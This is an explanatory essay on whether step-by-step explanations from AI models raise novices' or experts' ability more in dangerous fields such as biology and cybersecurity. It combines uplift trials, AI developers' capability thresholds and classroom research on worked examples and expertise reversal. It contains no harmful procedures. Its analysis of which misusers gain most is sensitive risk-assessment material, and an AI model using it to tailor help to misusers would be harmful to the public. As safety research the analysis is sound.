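# Whether stepwise explanations from AI models help novices more than experts in dangerous fields

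## What uplift is and how to compare novices with experts

AI models can explain a difficult task step by step, in plain language, to anyone who asks. This is useful in most fields but riskier in biology and computer security, where the know-how that serves a vaccine laboratory or a hospital's network team could also help someone start an epidemic or shut the hospital down. Few people want to do such things, and most who do lack the skill, which has helped protect the public alongside locks on laboratories and controls on materials. If AI models weaken that protection, it matters whose skill they raise. Help that goes mainly to beginners increases the number of people who can do a known kind of harm, while help that goes mainly to specialists adds few people but may make those few capable of something worse.

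Research on teaching gives some reason to expect that a model's step-by-step answers will help novices more than experts. Worked examples, which show a problem together with its full solution, tend to help beginners more than advanced students, and step-by-step answers are much like worked examples.

AI developers worry about both groups. In June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that models might help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, and might also assist highly skilled actors. It added that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also distinguishes between the two groups. One threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use known kinds of chemical or biological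 weapons. Another covers new weapons, for which Anthropic calls scarce human expertise the primary barrier. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as of May 2026, has a similar pair of tiers. Its second tier covers models that help novices create known threats, and its third includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. These tiers may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising a companion document, the Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

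### Better than whom?

Uplift is how much an AI model improves what people can do, compared with a control group of similar people without the model. The control group usually has internet access.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK government's AI safety institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human involved. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because it implies a gain, which some trials fail to find; the measured effect can be zero or negative.

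The choice of control group strongly affects measured uplift, because the same model gives less uplift over a better-equipped group. In interviews with Paskov and colleagues, 16 people who run such studies described control groups with only a search engine, with other software, or with access to human experts. Companies also use different baselines for their thresholds. OpenAI compares its second tier with the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic, for new weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore meet one threshold but not the other. People in a control group can also cheat by opening a chatbot on a phone, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

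A novice is a person with little or no training in the task, and an expert is a person trained and practised in it. Partly trained people fall between the two, with some relevant background but no experience of the particular task. AI companies' safety rules are mostly about this middle group. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example. A trial that recruits people with no laboratory experience therefore leaves partly open how much a model would help this group, since a biology graduate might make much more of the same advice.

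### Working, summary and explanation

A stepwise explanation is an output that gives the steps of a solution in order, with reasons, rather than only the result. It is easy to confuse with a chain of thought, the internal text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, trying approaches and dropping the ones that fail. A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and users of the main commercial models never see it in raw form.

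Users may see a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, the summary appears only if the developer asks for it, and it comes separately from the answer. In the guide's example, a question about the capital of France, the summary runs to several sentences, including a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm, while the answer is a single line naming Paris. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes a similar arrangement, in which a different model writes the summary and the newer Claude models leave it out by default. Models that people can download and run themselves are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such family, whose raw reasoning users can read.

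The explanation in the answer is the text that matters for who learns what, because it is the only one of the three that the model writes for a reader who wants to do the task. A reasoning model can think for ten minutes and reply in one sentence, while an older model with no separate reasoning stage can write out twelve numbered steps. So participants in a trial who use a reasoning model do not necessarily get stepwise explanations.

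OpenAI lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters among the examples for its lowest tier, which covers models that offer little more than a search engine does or that help experts only slightly. To reach the second tier, a model's help has to resemble a conversation with a specialist and enable the user to troubleshoot successfully. By this standard, help with troubleshooting is a stronger sign of a dangerous model than a list of steps.

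### Who gains more

Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate at some task from 5% to 15%, and an expert's from 50% to 70%. These numbers are invented but not outlandish. The expert gained more in percentage points (20 versus 10), but the novice gained more in relative terms, because the novice's success rate tripled while the expert's rose by a factor of 1.4.

| | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Odds ratio | Share of failures removed |
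|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 times | 3.4 | 11% |
| Expert | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.4 times | 2.3 | 40% |

The absolute gain is the difference between the two success rates in percentage points, and by that measure the expert gained twice as much as the novice. The novice gained far more in relative terms, measured as the ratio between the two rates. The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, also favours the novice, while counting the failures that AI removed favours the expert.

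All four columns are correct. If a hundred novices and a hundred experts each make an attempt, AI produces ten extra successes among the novices and twenty among the experts. Absolute gain is therefore the natural measure for counting successful attempts, while relative gain is better for measuring how much a small existing risk has grown. Neither measure shows whether anyone has passed the success threshold, the level of skill needed to complete a whole harmful task, because a person whose chance at one step has tripled may still be unable to complete the other steps.

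A ratio can mislead on its own, which is why Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers always report effects in their original units next to any standardised figure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of some 12 points, and AI users still got more than four in five answers wrong. The 4.16 is also an odds ratio, so it is higher than the ratio of the two success rates, which is roughly 3.5.

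The starting point limits the gain each measure can show. Someone who starts at 5% could in principle improve twentyfold, while someone who starts at 50% can at most double. Relative gains therefore tend to favour novices simply because they start lower.

The extreme versions of this problem are floor and ceiling effects. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everybody fails with or without help. A pass-or-fail score then stays near zero in both groups, even if the model taught people a good deal. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 157 participants in which almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Those exercises therefore provide very little evidence about who benefits more.

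A ceiling effect is the reverse. Experts who succeed 95% of the time can gain at most five points. If they gain two, explanations could still help them enormously on harder tasks, though a careless reader may conclude that explanations are useless to experts. An easy test will by itself make it look as if guidance stops working as people learn. The usual remedies are to try the tasks out beforehand, include a range of difficulty, and give credit for partial progress.

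Time saved can reveal gains that success rates miss, since an expert who already succeeds at every task can still finish in half the time. Among participants who completed a challenge, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, compared with 1.4 times for participants with technical backgrounds. Neither figure was statistically significant. These times also cover only the people who finished. If AI helps some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their slower times raise the AI group's average, so the true saving may be larger than the measured one.

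### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly give half the novices and half the experts brief answers, and give the rest stepwise explanations. The same model would write both versions, with the same final answer and accuracy, so that only the steps and reasons differed. Everyone would attempt the same tasks under the same time limit, and the tasks would vary enough in difficulty that novices' scores would not bunch near zero or experts' near the maximum.

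The result is a difference between two differences:

(novices with steps − novices with brief answers) − (experts with steps − experts with brief answers)

A positive number means that novices gained more from the detail. If the second bracket is zero, the detail did not help experts, and if it is negative, the detail made them do worse. The researchers would have to choose between absolute and relative gains before seeing any data, because in the invented figures above that choice changes which group appears to gain more. To measure the uplift itself, they would need two more groups, one of novices and one of experts, working without AI.

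Such an experiment needs a large sample. Kelly and colleagues note that testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself. An ordinary comparison takes the difference between the averages of two halves of the sample, while the double difference uses the averages of four quarters. Each quarter has half as many people as a half, so its average has twice the variance, and four of these variances add up instead of two.

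Suppose the invented success rates of 5% for novices and 50% for experts come from brief answers, and the rates of 15% and 70% come from stepwise explanations. Experts then gain ten percentage points more than novices. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had 110 participants. With that many people split into four groups, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' gains would be about 30 points in either direction, too wide to detect a gap of ten. Reducing the margin to ten points would take close to a thousand people, and only three of the 16 studies had more than that.

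Most existing trials test something else. Of those 16 studies, 15 were randomised trials that compared people who had access to a language model with people who did not, without controlling how much detail the model gave. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its second study assigned novices to one of five conditions: no added guidance, a three-step framework drawn from earlier interviews with expert tutors, or one of three sets of guidance written by a model. Two of the model-written sets differed in whether the guidance had to come in three steps. This design varies the content of the help, as a direct test should, but it included only novices, so it cannot show whether they benefit more than experts.

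Many trials of dangerous skills leave out experts for practical reasons. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial with 153 novices points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new work than for work that follows an established protocol.

An access trial can still provide some evidence about explanations, but interpreting it takes some guesswork because participants use the model as they like. One may ask for a full procedure, another may check a single fact, and a third may have the model write the code and learn nothing. The METR post describes such trials as measuring the model's ability together with participants' ability to use it. It reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the model troubleshoot their experiments.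 Researchers use the term elicitation for getting the best available help from a model. Novices may well be worse at it, since it is hard to ask a good question about a procedure one does not understand. An expert could therefore gain more than a novice from access to a model, even if any given explanation would help the novice more.

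## Classroom experiments on worked examples and expertise

Since the 1980s, education researchers have run experiments that vary how detailed the help is, and often how much the learner already knows, as a direct test of AI explanations would. These experiments taught algebra, electrical circuits and Shakespeare rather than pathogens or network intrusion, and their explanations were written by people, not AI models.

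### Why searching for a solution teaches beginners little

Most of this work draws on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed. The theory starts from working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment but can handle only a few new items at once and soon loses them. Long-term memory has no such limit in practice. People who know a subject well have stored much of it there as schemas, which are organised patterns that let them recognise a type of problem and recall what to do about it. A schema counts as a single item in working memory, however much detail it contains.

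Chess shows how much schemas matter. Masters remember positions from real games far better than weekend players do, but both groups get only about 30% right when the pieces are placed at random, as Sweller and colleagues describe. Masters do better on real positions because they have learned to recognise tens of thousands of them and the best moves for each, not because they have better memories in general.

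A beginner has no schema for the problem and has to search for a solution by trying an operation, comparing the result with the goal, remembering what failed and trying something else. This search uses working memory, leaving little room for noticing what kind of problem it is or why the successful move worked. The beginner would need to remember those things to do better next time, so a beginner can solve a problem and learn almost nothing from it.

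A worked example shows students how to solve a problem, so they can use their limited working memory to study the solution instead of searching for it. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes written guidance as a partial substitute for missing schemas, because it directs a beginner's attention much as an expert's knowledge would.

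Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, the mental work that the material demands, from extraneous load, the mental work that contributes nothing to learning. For a beginner, searching blindly for a solution is extraneous load. Kalyuga argues that for someone who already knows the procedure, the written steps become extraneous load, because matching each line against the procedure in memory uses up capacity without teaching anything. This is how the theory explains the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping, or does harm, as learners gain knowledge. Kalyuga expects the interference to be worst when knowledgeable learners cannot avoid reading the steps they do not need.

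### One solution, two readers

Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, reprint a typical worked example. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls at random without putting the first one back. What is the chance of drawing a red ball first and a white ball second? The solution has three steps:

1. The box holds five balls, three of them red, so the chance of red on the first draw is 3/5.
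2. Four balls remain, two of them white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4.
3. The chance of red and then white is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20 = 3/10.

Suppose a beginner who knows fractions but not probability gets the problem without the solution. The beginner might take 3/5 for red and 2/5 for white, then wonder whether to add or multiply. Adding gives 1, which looks wrong because it would make the result certain. Multiplying gives 6/25, which is also wrong because the second fraction ignores the ball that has left the box, but the beginner can't tell that from the answer. A beginner who has the solution sees the total fall from five to four in step 2 and can concentrate on working out why.

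An expert recognises two draws without replacement and has the answer within seconds, perhaps by counting pairs. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of balls, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them are red and then white, which gives 6/20. To follow the printed solution, the expert has to confirm that a product of two fractions agrees with this count, and learns nothing from doing so. This takes only a few seconds for one easy problem, but over an hour of study the seconds add up, and the expert could have used the time for harder problems.

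Atkinson and colleagues draw on a model of skill learning with four overlapping stages: learners copy known examples, follow rules they can put into words, perform smoothly without consulting the rules, and finally recall solutions directly from a large stock of past cases. In their account, studying examples is most useful while learners are still copying or beginning to form rules, and fluency comes from practice. If the same holds in a laboratory, a written explanation should help a novice who does not know what to do next more than one who knows but lacks the manual skill. They also note that people at the last stage may still study other experts' work to refine their own, so examples keep some value for experienced people.

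### The algebra experiments

The first major test of worked examples was *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), in which Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments. One compared mathematics students in Year 9, in Year 11 and at university. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at distinguishing those that looked alike but needed different solutions, much as schema theory would suggest.

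In the other four experiments, some students studied worked examples while others solved conventional problems. The students who studied examples finished much faster. They also solved similar new problems faster afterwards and made fewer mathematical errors. In the fifth experiment, which held study time equal, they took roughly half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to notes on the paper by Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning.

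The benefit appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples, and even modest variations removed it. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know algebra as a small number of schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after much practice with a wider range of problems. This limit also matters outside the classroom, because an experiment or a computer network seldom behaves exactly as it did in the example.

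Later researchers got better results on unfamiliar problems by changing the examples. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study in which Paas and van Merriënboer gave technical-school students six geometry problems, either to solve or with the solutions supplied. Some students got problems of one type, and others got a mixture. Students who had studied solutions did better on a test that combined the methods in new ways, and they also gained more from the mixture than students who had solved the problems themselves. Reed and Bolstad found that a simple example together with a complex one prepared students better than one example with a written general procedure.

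The layout of the steps also matters. Catrambone found that students adapted a solution more successfully when the example grouped its steps by purpose. Labeling each group helped, whatever the label's wording, and so did putting each group on its own line. A bad layout can cancel the benefit of worked examples. When Tarmizi and Sweller separated the text of geometry solutions from the diagrams, students who studied the solutions did no better than students who solved problems, and they took longer on the test. The benefit returned when the text was inside the diagram.

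### Trainees who outgrew their examples

Sweller and Cooper's results concern beginners. Kalyuga, Sweller and others followed the same trainees for several weeks, training them intensively between tests, to find out what happens as people learn. In work from 2001, Kalyuga and colleagues gave mechanical trade apprentices either worked examples or problems to solve. One task was to write programs for relay circuits, which use switches to control machinery.

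Kalyuga's review reports the results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. For the 24 apprentices who wrote programs, worked examples had an advantage of 0.90 at first, which is large by the usual conventions. After training, the advantage fell to 0.23.

The table shows this result with four others from the review. Positive figures favour worked examples, and negative figures favour the alternative.

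| Task | Alternative to worked examples | Less knowledge | More knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Equations for relay circuits | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 | 0.49 |
| Equations for relay circuits | Exploring circuits on screen | 0.69 | −0.33 | 1.02 |
| Using a database program | Exploring the program | 0.91 | −0.31 | 1.22 |
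| Coordinate geometry | Solving problems | 1.20 | −0.36 | 1.56 |

The relay-circuit rows follow the same people over time, while the last two rows compare different people. According to the published summary of the apprentice study, worked examples were better at first and problem solving was better later, but neither of the study's two experiments shows the whole change. In the programming task, the advantage of worked examples shrank but did not reverse. In the equation task, where the apprentices already knew something about the subject, neither method was clearly better at first, and problem solving was better after training. The comparison with on-screen exploration shows the complete reversal within one group of trainees.

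These experiments were small. If 24 trainees are split evenly between two methods, the margin of error on the effect is more than 0.8 in either direction. No single row is strong evidence, but all five change in the same direction, which is better evidence. Reviews can also overstate an effect if researchers don't publish experiments that found none.

Explanatory text, which is closer to what AI models write, can also help novices but hinder more experienced learners. In a 1998 experiment, trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams with or without explanations printed inside them. The explanations gave novices an advantage of 1.67 on a test of operation and troubleshooting, and 1.89 on a test of finding faults. After extensive training, these became disadvantages of 0.44 and 0.88, and trainees rated the bare diagram as easier to learn from. McNamara and colleagues found a less complete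 reversal with a science text. On questions that required inference or problem solving, added explanations helped readers who knew little, while knowledgeable readers did better with a sparse version. Both groups did better with the fuller version on questions about what the text had stated.

Kalyuga points out in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that experts usually still perform better than novices under every method. The reversal is in which method works better for each group. Kalyuga also notes that it is often incomplete when the two groups do not differ much in knowledge.

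The difficulty of a task also affects who benefits from help. Lee and colleagues added pictures, such as a burner to represent temperature, to a simulation of how gases behave. When pupils had two quantities to consider, the pictures helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. The pictures helped both groups when there were three quantities, which made the task demanding for everybody. Experts may therefore still benefit from guidance when a problem is hard enough to strain working memory, so step-by-step help might also be of some use to specialists attempting something new.

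### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses reduce the problem of small samples by combining the results of many studies. For *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) screened 8,033 abstracts and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effects. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples would do better than about 68% of students in the comparison group. The effect was medium-sized whether students used the examples while first learning a skill or while practising it. Correct examples alone worked better than deliberately faulty ones, whether the faulty ones were used alone or combined with correct ones.

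Surprisingly, worked examples had a smaller effect with self-explanation prompts than without them. These prompts ask students to explain to themselves why each step follows. Teachers often recommend them because a student who reads passively may think a solution makes sense without understanding it. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that students' own explanations are often poor, so the prompts take up time and attention with little benefit.

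Other evidence favours the prompts. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) reports results from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, in which self-explanation had positive average effects of 0.36 for students who studied worked examples, 0.48 for those who solved problems and 0.79 for those who read a text. Bisra and colleagues pooled tests of self-explanation itself, whereas Barbieri and colleagues covered only mathematics and compared examples with and without prompts largely across different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Prompts probably add less to a worked example than to an ordinary text, perhaps because the example already supplies much of the reasoning. If so, someone with a clear and correct solution can learn a good deal from it without a teacher's prompting.

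*A cornerstone of adaptivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, is the most comprehensive evidence comparing novices and experts. It covers 60 studies with 176 effects and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's article for teachers, *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Compared with teaching that gave little support, teaching that gave a lot raised learning by 0.505 standard deviations for students with little prior knowledge and lowered it by 0.428 for students with high prior knowledge.

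Subtracting the second figure from the first gives about 0.93 standard deviations, which is large for research on teaching. The ideal AI experiment would produce the same kind of double difference. Students in the low-support groups still had some teaching or practice, so knowledgeable students may still have learned something from the fuller version despite the effect of −0.428. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Support in these studies covers more than worked examples, so the figures describe guidance in general.

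### Is load the real cause?

Researchers cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they usually ask students to rate how difficult a task was or how much mental effort it took. These ratings may partly reflect boredom or confidence. Cognitive load theory is also flexible, because load that is useful for a beginner counts as wasteful for an expert. A researcher who already knows the result of an experiment can therefore nearly always describe it as too much load of some kind.

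Defenders of the theory can reply that, as Kalyuga recounts, it predicted the reversal by extending earlier work on redundant information. Some evidence also comes from behaviour rather than ratings. In experiments by Yeung and colleagues, school pupils understood a passage better when definitions of hard words appeared directly above them, while university students did better with a separate glossary at the end. The time students spent consulting the definitions supported the view that the older students were processing material they did not need.

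Other explanations remain possible. A newsletter essay, *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, summarises an influential review by Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller and questions its account of why imagining the steps of a solution, instead of reading them, helps experienced students but not beginners. The review attributes the difference to overloaded working memory, while the essay suggests that beginners do not remember enough to imagine anything useful. McNamara and colleagues thought that knowledgeable readers did better with a sparse text because they had to think harder to fill the gaps. Motivation may matter too, since experts can lose interest when they have to sit through the basics.

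The test results hold whichever explanation is right, but what to expect in other settings depends on the explanation. If experts do worse because redundant text distracts them, they can avoid most of the harm by skipping it. But if they do worse because a full solution leaves them less to think about, skipping the explanation and using the answer would not help them learn, though it might still help them finish the task.

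### Experts who are students

In this research, an expert is often a student who is a few weeks ahead. Kalyuga explicitly defines expertise narrowly, as the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks. By that definition, a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. In the coordinate geometry study, the researchers gave high-school students a preliminary test and treated the upper half as the more knowledgeable group. These findings don't show how a virologist or a professional penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems to find weaknesses) would respond to a step-by-step answer.

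Comparisons between groups raise a further problem, because students who know more may also be older, more able or more interested. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, objected that nobody had yet tested the effect by creating expertise experimentally, for example by training some randomly chosen participants and not others. Kalyuga's studies avoid comparing different people by following the same trainees over time, but everyone received the training, so no randomly chosen group remained novices for comparison.

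A study of Shakespeare readers by Oksa and colleagues included people with much deeper knowledge. Novices learned more from extracts with a modern translation and explanatory notes than from the original text alone, while highly skilled Shakespeare readers did better without the notes. The experts could not help checking the notes against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the play. Checking is wasted effort when the notes are sound, but it would protect readers from notes that were wrong, and novices know too little to do this checking.

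The narrow definition is useful for judging AI models because it allows a person's expertise to vary by task. A biologist with twenty years' experience may be fluent in one laboratory method and a beginner at another. Cognitive load theory would predict that this biologist finds detailed steps tiresome for the familiar method and helpful for the new one. A trial that classifies people by degree or job title could therefore miss an expertise reversal, or find that its "experts" gain a great deal simply because the tasks were new to them.

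### Better-supported practice and productive failure

Many early experiments compared worked examples with solving problems alone, which is a weak comparison. A fairer one is with students who get help when they are stuck. Two experiments in *The worked-example effect* (2009) used a Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students while they solve problems. One group used the standard version, and the other used a version with worked examples whose steps were gradually removed. In the first experiment, students with examples reached comparable skill and understanding in less time, and the second experiment also found a time saving. Salden, Koedinger and colleagues reviewed eight such studies in three subjects and also found that examples mainly saved time, with perhaps some improvement in learning. They suggest that examples may work partly by giving novices the necessary information sooner.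 As with uplift, the advantage shrinks when the comparison group is already well equipped.

Research on productive failure seems to contradict the claim that searching for a solution wastes a beginner's effort. Productive failure is the education researcher Manu Kapur's term for lessons in which students try a problem they have not learned to solve, usually fail, and are then taught how to solve it. In many of these studies, students who tried the problem first later understood the underlying idea better than students who were taught first, and were better at applying it to new problems. The failed attempt may make them notice what they do not know, so that they pay closer attention to the solution.

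Research on productive failure conflicts with research on worked examples less than it seems to, because students in productive failure lessons still get the full solution. The results concern when to give the solution and do not show that beginners would learn more without it. The two lines of research also tend to emphasise different outcomes. Sweller and Cooper found that worked examples improved speed and accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, while advocates of productive failure mostly point to understanding and transfer.

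Prior knowledge may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Reisslein and colleagues taught circuit analysis to university engineering students. Some studied each example before solving a matching problem, while others tried the problem first and could consult the example afterwards. Students with less prior knowledge did 0.33 standard deviations better with the example first, and those with more did 0.37 better with the problem first, but with about 60 students at each level, both differences are within their margins of error. Other experiments on the order of examples and problems found mixed results, though on average beginners did somewhat better when the example came first. Someone who works on a task until stuck and then asks an AI model for the solution works in much the same order as students in a productive-failure lesson, and may learn more from the answer than someone who asks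 at once.

### Fading

If full solutions suit beginners and independent practice suits people who know more, teachers can move students from one to the other by fading, which means removing the steps gradually. With the coloured balls, a student would first study all three steps. The next problem, with different numbers, would supply steps 1 and 2 and leave the multiplication to the student. A third would supply only step 1, and a fourth would supply none. Researchers call this backward fading because the last step is removed first. Each problem gives the student only one more step to work out, and until the fourth, the student starts from a correct partial solution.

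How quickly students should move from worked examples to solving problems on their own depends on how much they already know. In another study by Reisslein, students with little knowledge did better with a slow transition than with a fast one, by 1.30 standard deviations, while students with more knowledge did better with the fast transition, by 0.47. Fading that starts too early can leave beginners searching for solutions again. In the engineering study, less knowledgeable students did slightly better with complete examples followed by practice than with faded examples.

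A teacher can also fade other kinds of guidance. Nückles and colleagues asked university psychology students to keep journals about what they were learning, and gave some of them prompts to guide their writing. The prompts helped at first. By the second half of the semester, they made no difference to learning, and students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort than students without prompts. The researchers then removed the prompts in stages for some students, based on how well each had done in the previous stage. These students did better than those who kept the prompts throughout.

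## How explanations from a model differ from a teacher's examples

The classroom experiments lead to four predictions about novices and experts who get stepwise explanations from an AI model.

Prediction 1 is that novices gain more than experts from the same stepwise explanation. The explanation partly makes up for the schemas a novice lacks, while an expert already knows most of what it contains. The prediction can be right even if experts also gain something.

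Prediction 2, the bolder one, is that experts gain nothing from the explanation or do worse with it. One reason is that redundant steps use up an expert's attention. Another is that reading a solution takes time away from the practice that advanced learners need. But the learners in the supporting studies had largely mastered the kind of task they were tested on, so the prediction may not hold for specialists who attempt something new or very hard.

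Prediction 3 is that novices gain most where the missing knowledge can be put into words, and least where the task needs practised skill. An explanation consists of words, so it leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually gain by practice or from a mentor. Someone who has never made bread can read "knead until elastic" in a recipe and not know what elastic dough feels like. Most of the teaching evidence also comes from problems with an algorithmic solution, meaning a fixed procedure that leads to the answer. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, describes the benefit of worked examples as robust for these problems. Researchers only later tested whether examples also help beginners with problems that have no such procedure.

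Some tacit knowledge is easier to write down than experts think. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, a model read conversations in which novice and expert tutors responded to children's maths mistakes, then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People with no experience of tutoring maths came closer to expert quality with this guidance than with a framework drawn from interviews with expert tutors. The experts evidently knew more than they had managed to tell the interviewers. But writing a reply to a child is a verbal skill, so the result gives little reason to expect the same for manual and visual skills.

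Prediction 4 is that errors in an explanation hinder novices more than experts, because novices cannot spot them. Experts can check what they read against what they know, as the skilled Shakespeare readers did.

Errors therefore reduce the advantage that Prediction 1 gives to novices, but on a hard task they may not reduce it much. Suppose that 5% of novices and 50% of experts succeed without help. A correct explanation raises these rates to 25% and 55%, and a faulty one lowers them to 2% and 49%. (All these numbers are invented.) Getting the faulty version instead of the correct one costs novices 23 percentage points and experts only 6, as Prediction 4 would have it. If the model is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the average gains in percentage points are:

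novices: 20*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

experts: 5*p* − 1(1 − *p*)

Novices still gain more whenever *p* is above about 12%. Their chance of success starts so close to zero that a bad explanation can barely lower it, although following one may waste their time and materials. A novice who guesses on a question with two possible answers starts at 50%, and a bad explanation can lower that chance much further. Many experiments on misleading explanations use such questions, so they may exaggerate how much errors would hold back a novice attempting something very difficult.

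### Learning a task and finishing it

Researchers in the classroom studies usually tested students afterwards, without the examples. Someone misusing a model can keep it open throughout and only needs to finish the task. Sweller and Cooper considered the solution to any single problem unimportant, because the purpose of solving it was to build a schema for later problems. A misuser wants that one solution and may never need the schema.

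This difference should make explanations look better for both groups than they do in the classroom. Novices can copy steps they don't understand, and when a problem departs from the example, they can ask for a new explanation instead of adapting the old one. Experts miss some practice when they read a solution, but they can still complete the job. One of the two reasons for Prediction 2 therefore no longer applies, because the harm to experts from missed practice appears only in later tests.

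Trials of AI tutors have found mixed effects on learning. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores. The margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly half a standard deviation.

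Stronger students gained most, contrary to what Prediction 1 might suggest. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting score. If that relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and one who started one above gained about 0.45. Google suspects that motivation, reading ability and familiarity with computers held the weaker students back.

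The form of the help may also have mattered. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2%. Students were solving problems with support, which the classroom research recommends for people who already have some knowledge, and they seldom saw anything like a worked example. The trial is therefore weak evidence against Prediction 1, but it does show that giving everyone an AI tutor does not necessarily narrow the gap between strong and weak students.

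Results at universities vary too. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran an experiment with 334 students preparing for an exam that paid them for good results. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and some could use it freely. AI tutoring improved learning. At a selective university in Chile, by contrast, encouraging econometrics students to use an AI assistant made for their course raised their reported use of it but did not improve their midterm results. Guidance before the final exam on how to use the assistant to learn did improve performance. Students who let an assistant do the thinking could complete more exercises and still learn little, so unchanged exam results don't rule out a large uplift while students are using the assistant.

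Workplace studies come closer to the misuser's situation, because they measure what people get done while using a model. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service. These results are close to Predictions 1 and 2, although the assistant offered wording to use rather than an explanation to study.

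*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which small-business owners in Kenya could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

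Novices seem to gain most when the model's output is ready to use, and least when they have to choose among suggestions and put them into practice. For example, a support agent who receives a reply that fits the customer can send it almost unchanged, while a shopkeeper who receives several plausible ideas has to judge which of them suits the shop. A complex harmful project would involve both kinds of work, so a novice might move quickly through some parts and choose badly in others.

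### When the explanation is wrong

Teachers check their examples before they hand them out. A model writes a new explanation for each user, nobody checks it, and it can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

Education researchers have studied errors by deliberately putting them into worked examples. Große and Renkl (2007) gave some learners only correct examples and others an equal mixture of correct and faulty ones. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (2022) reports that, in their study, learners who knew little did better with correct examples alone, while those who knew more did better with the mixture. Working out why a step is wrong makes people think about when a rule applies, but they need some knowledge to work it out.

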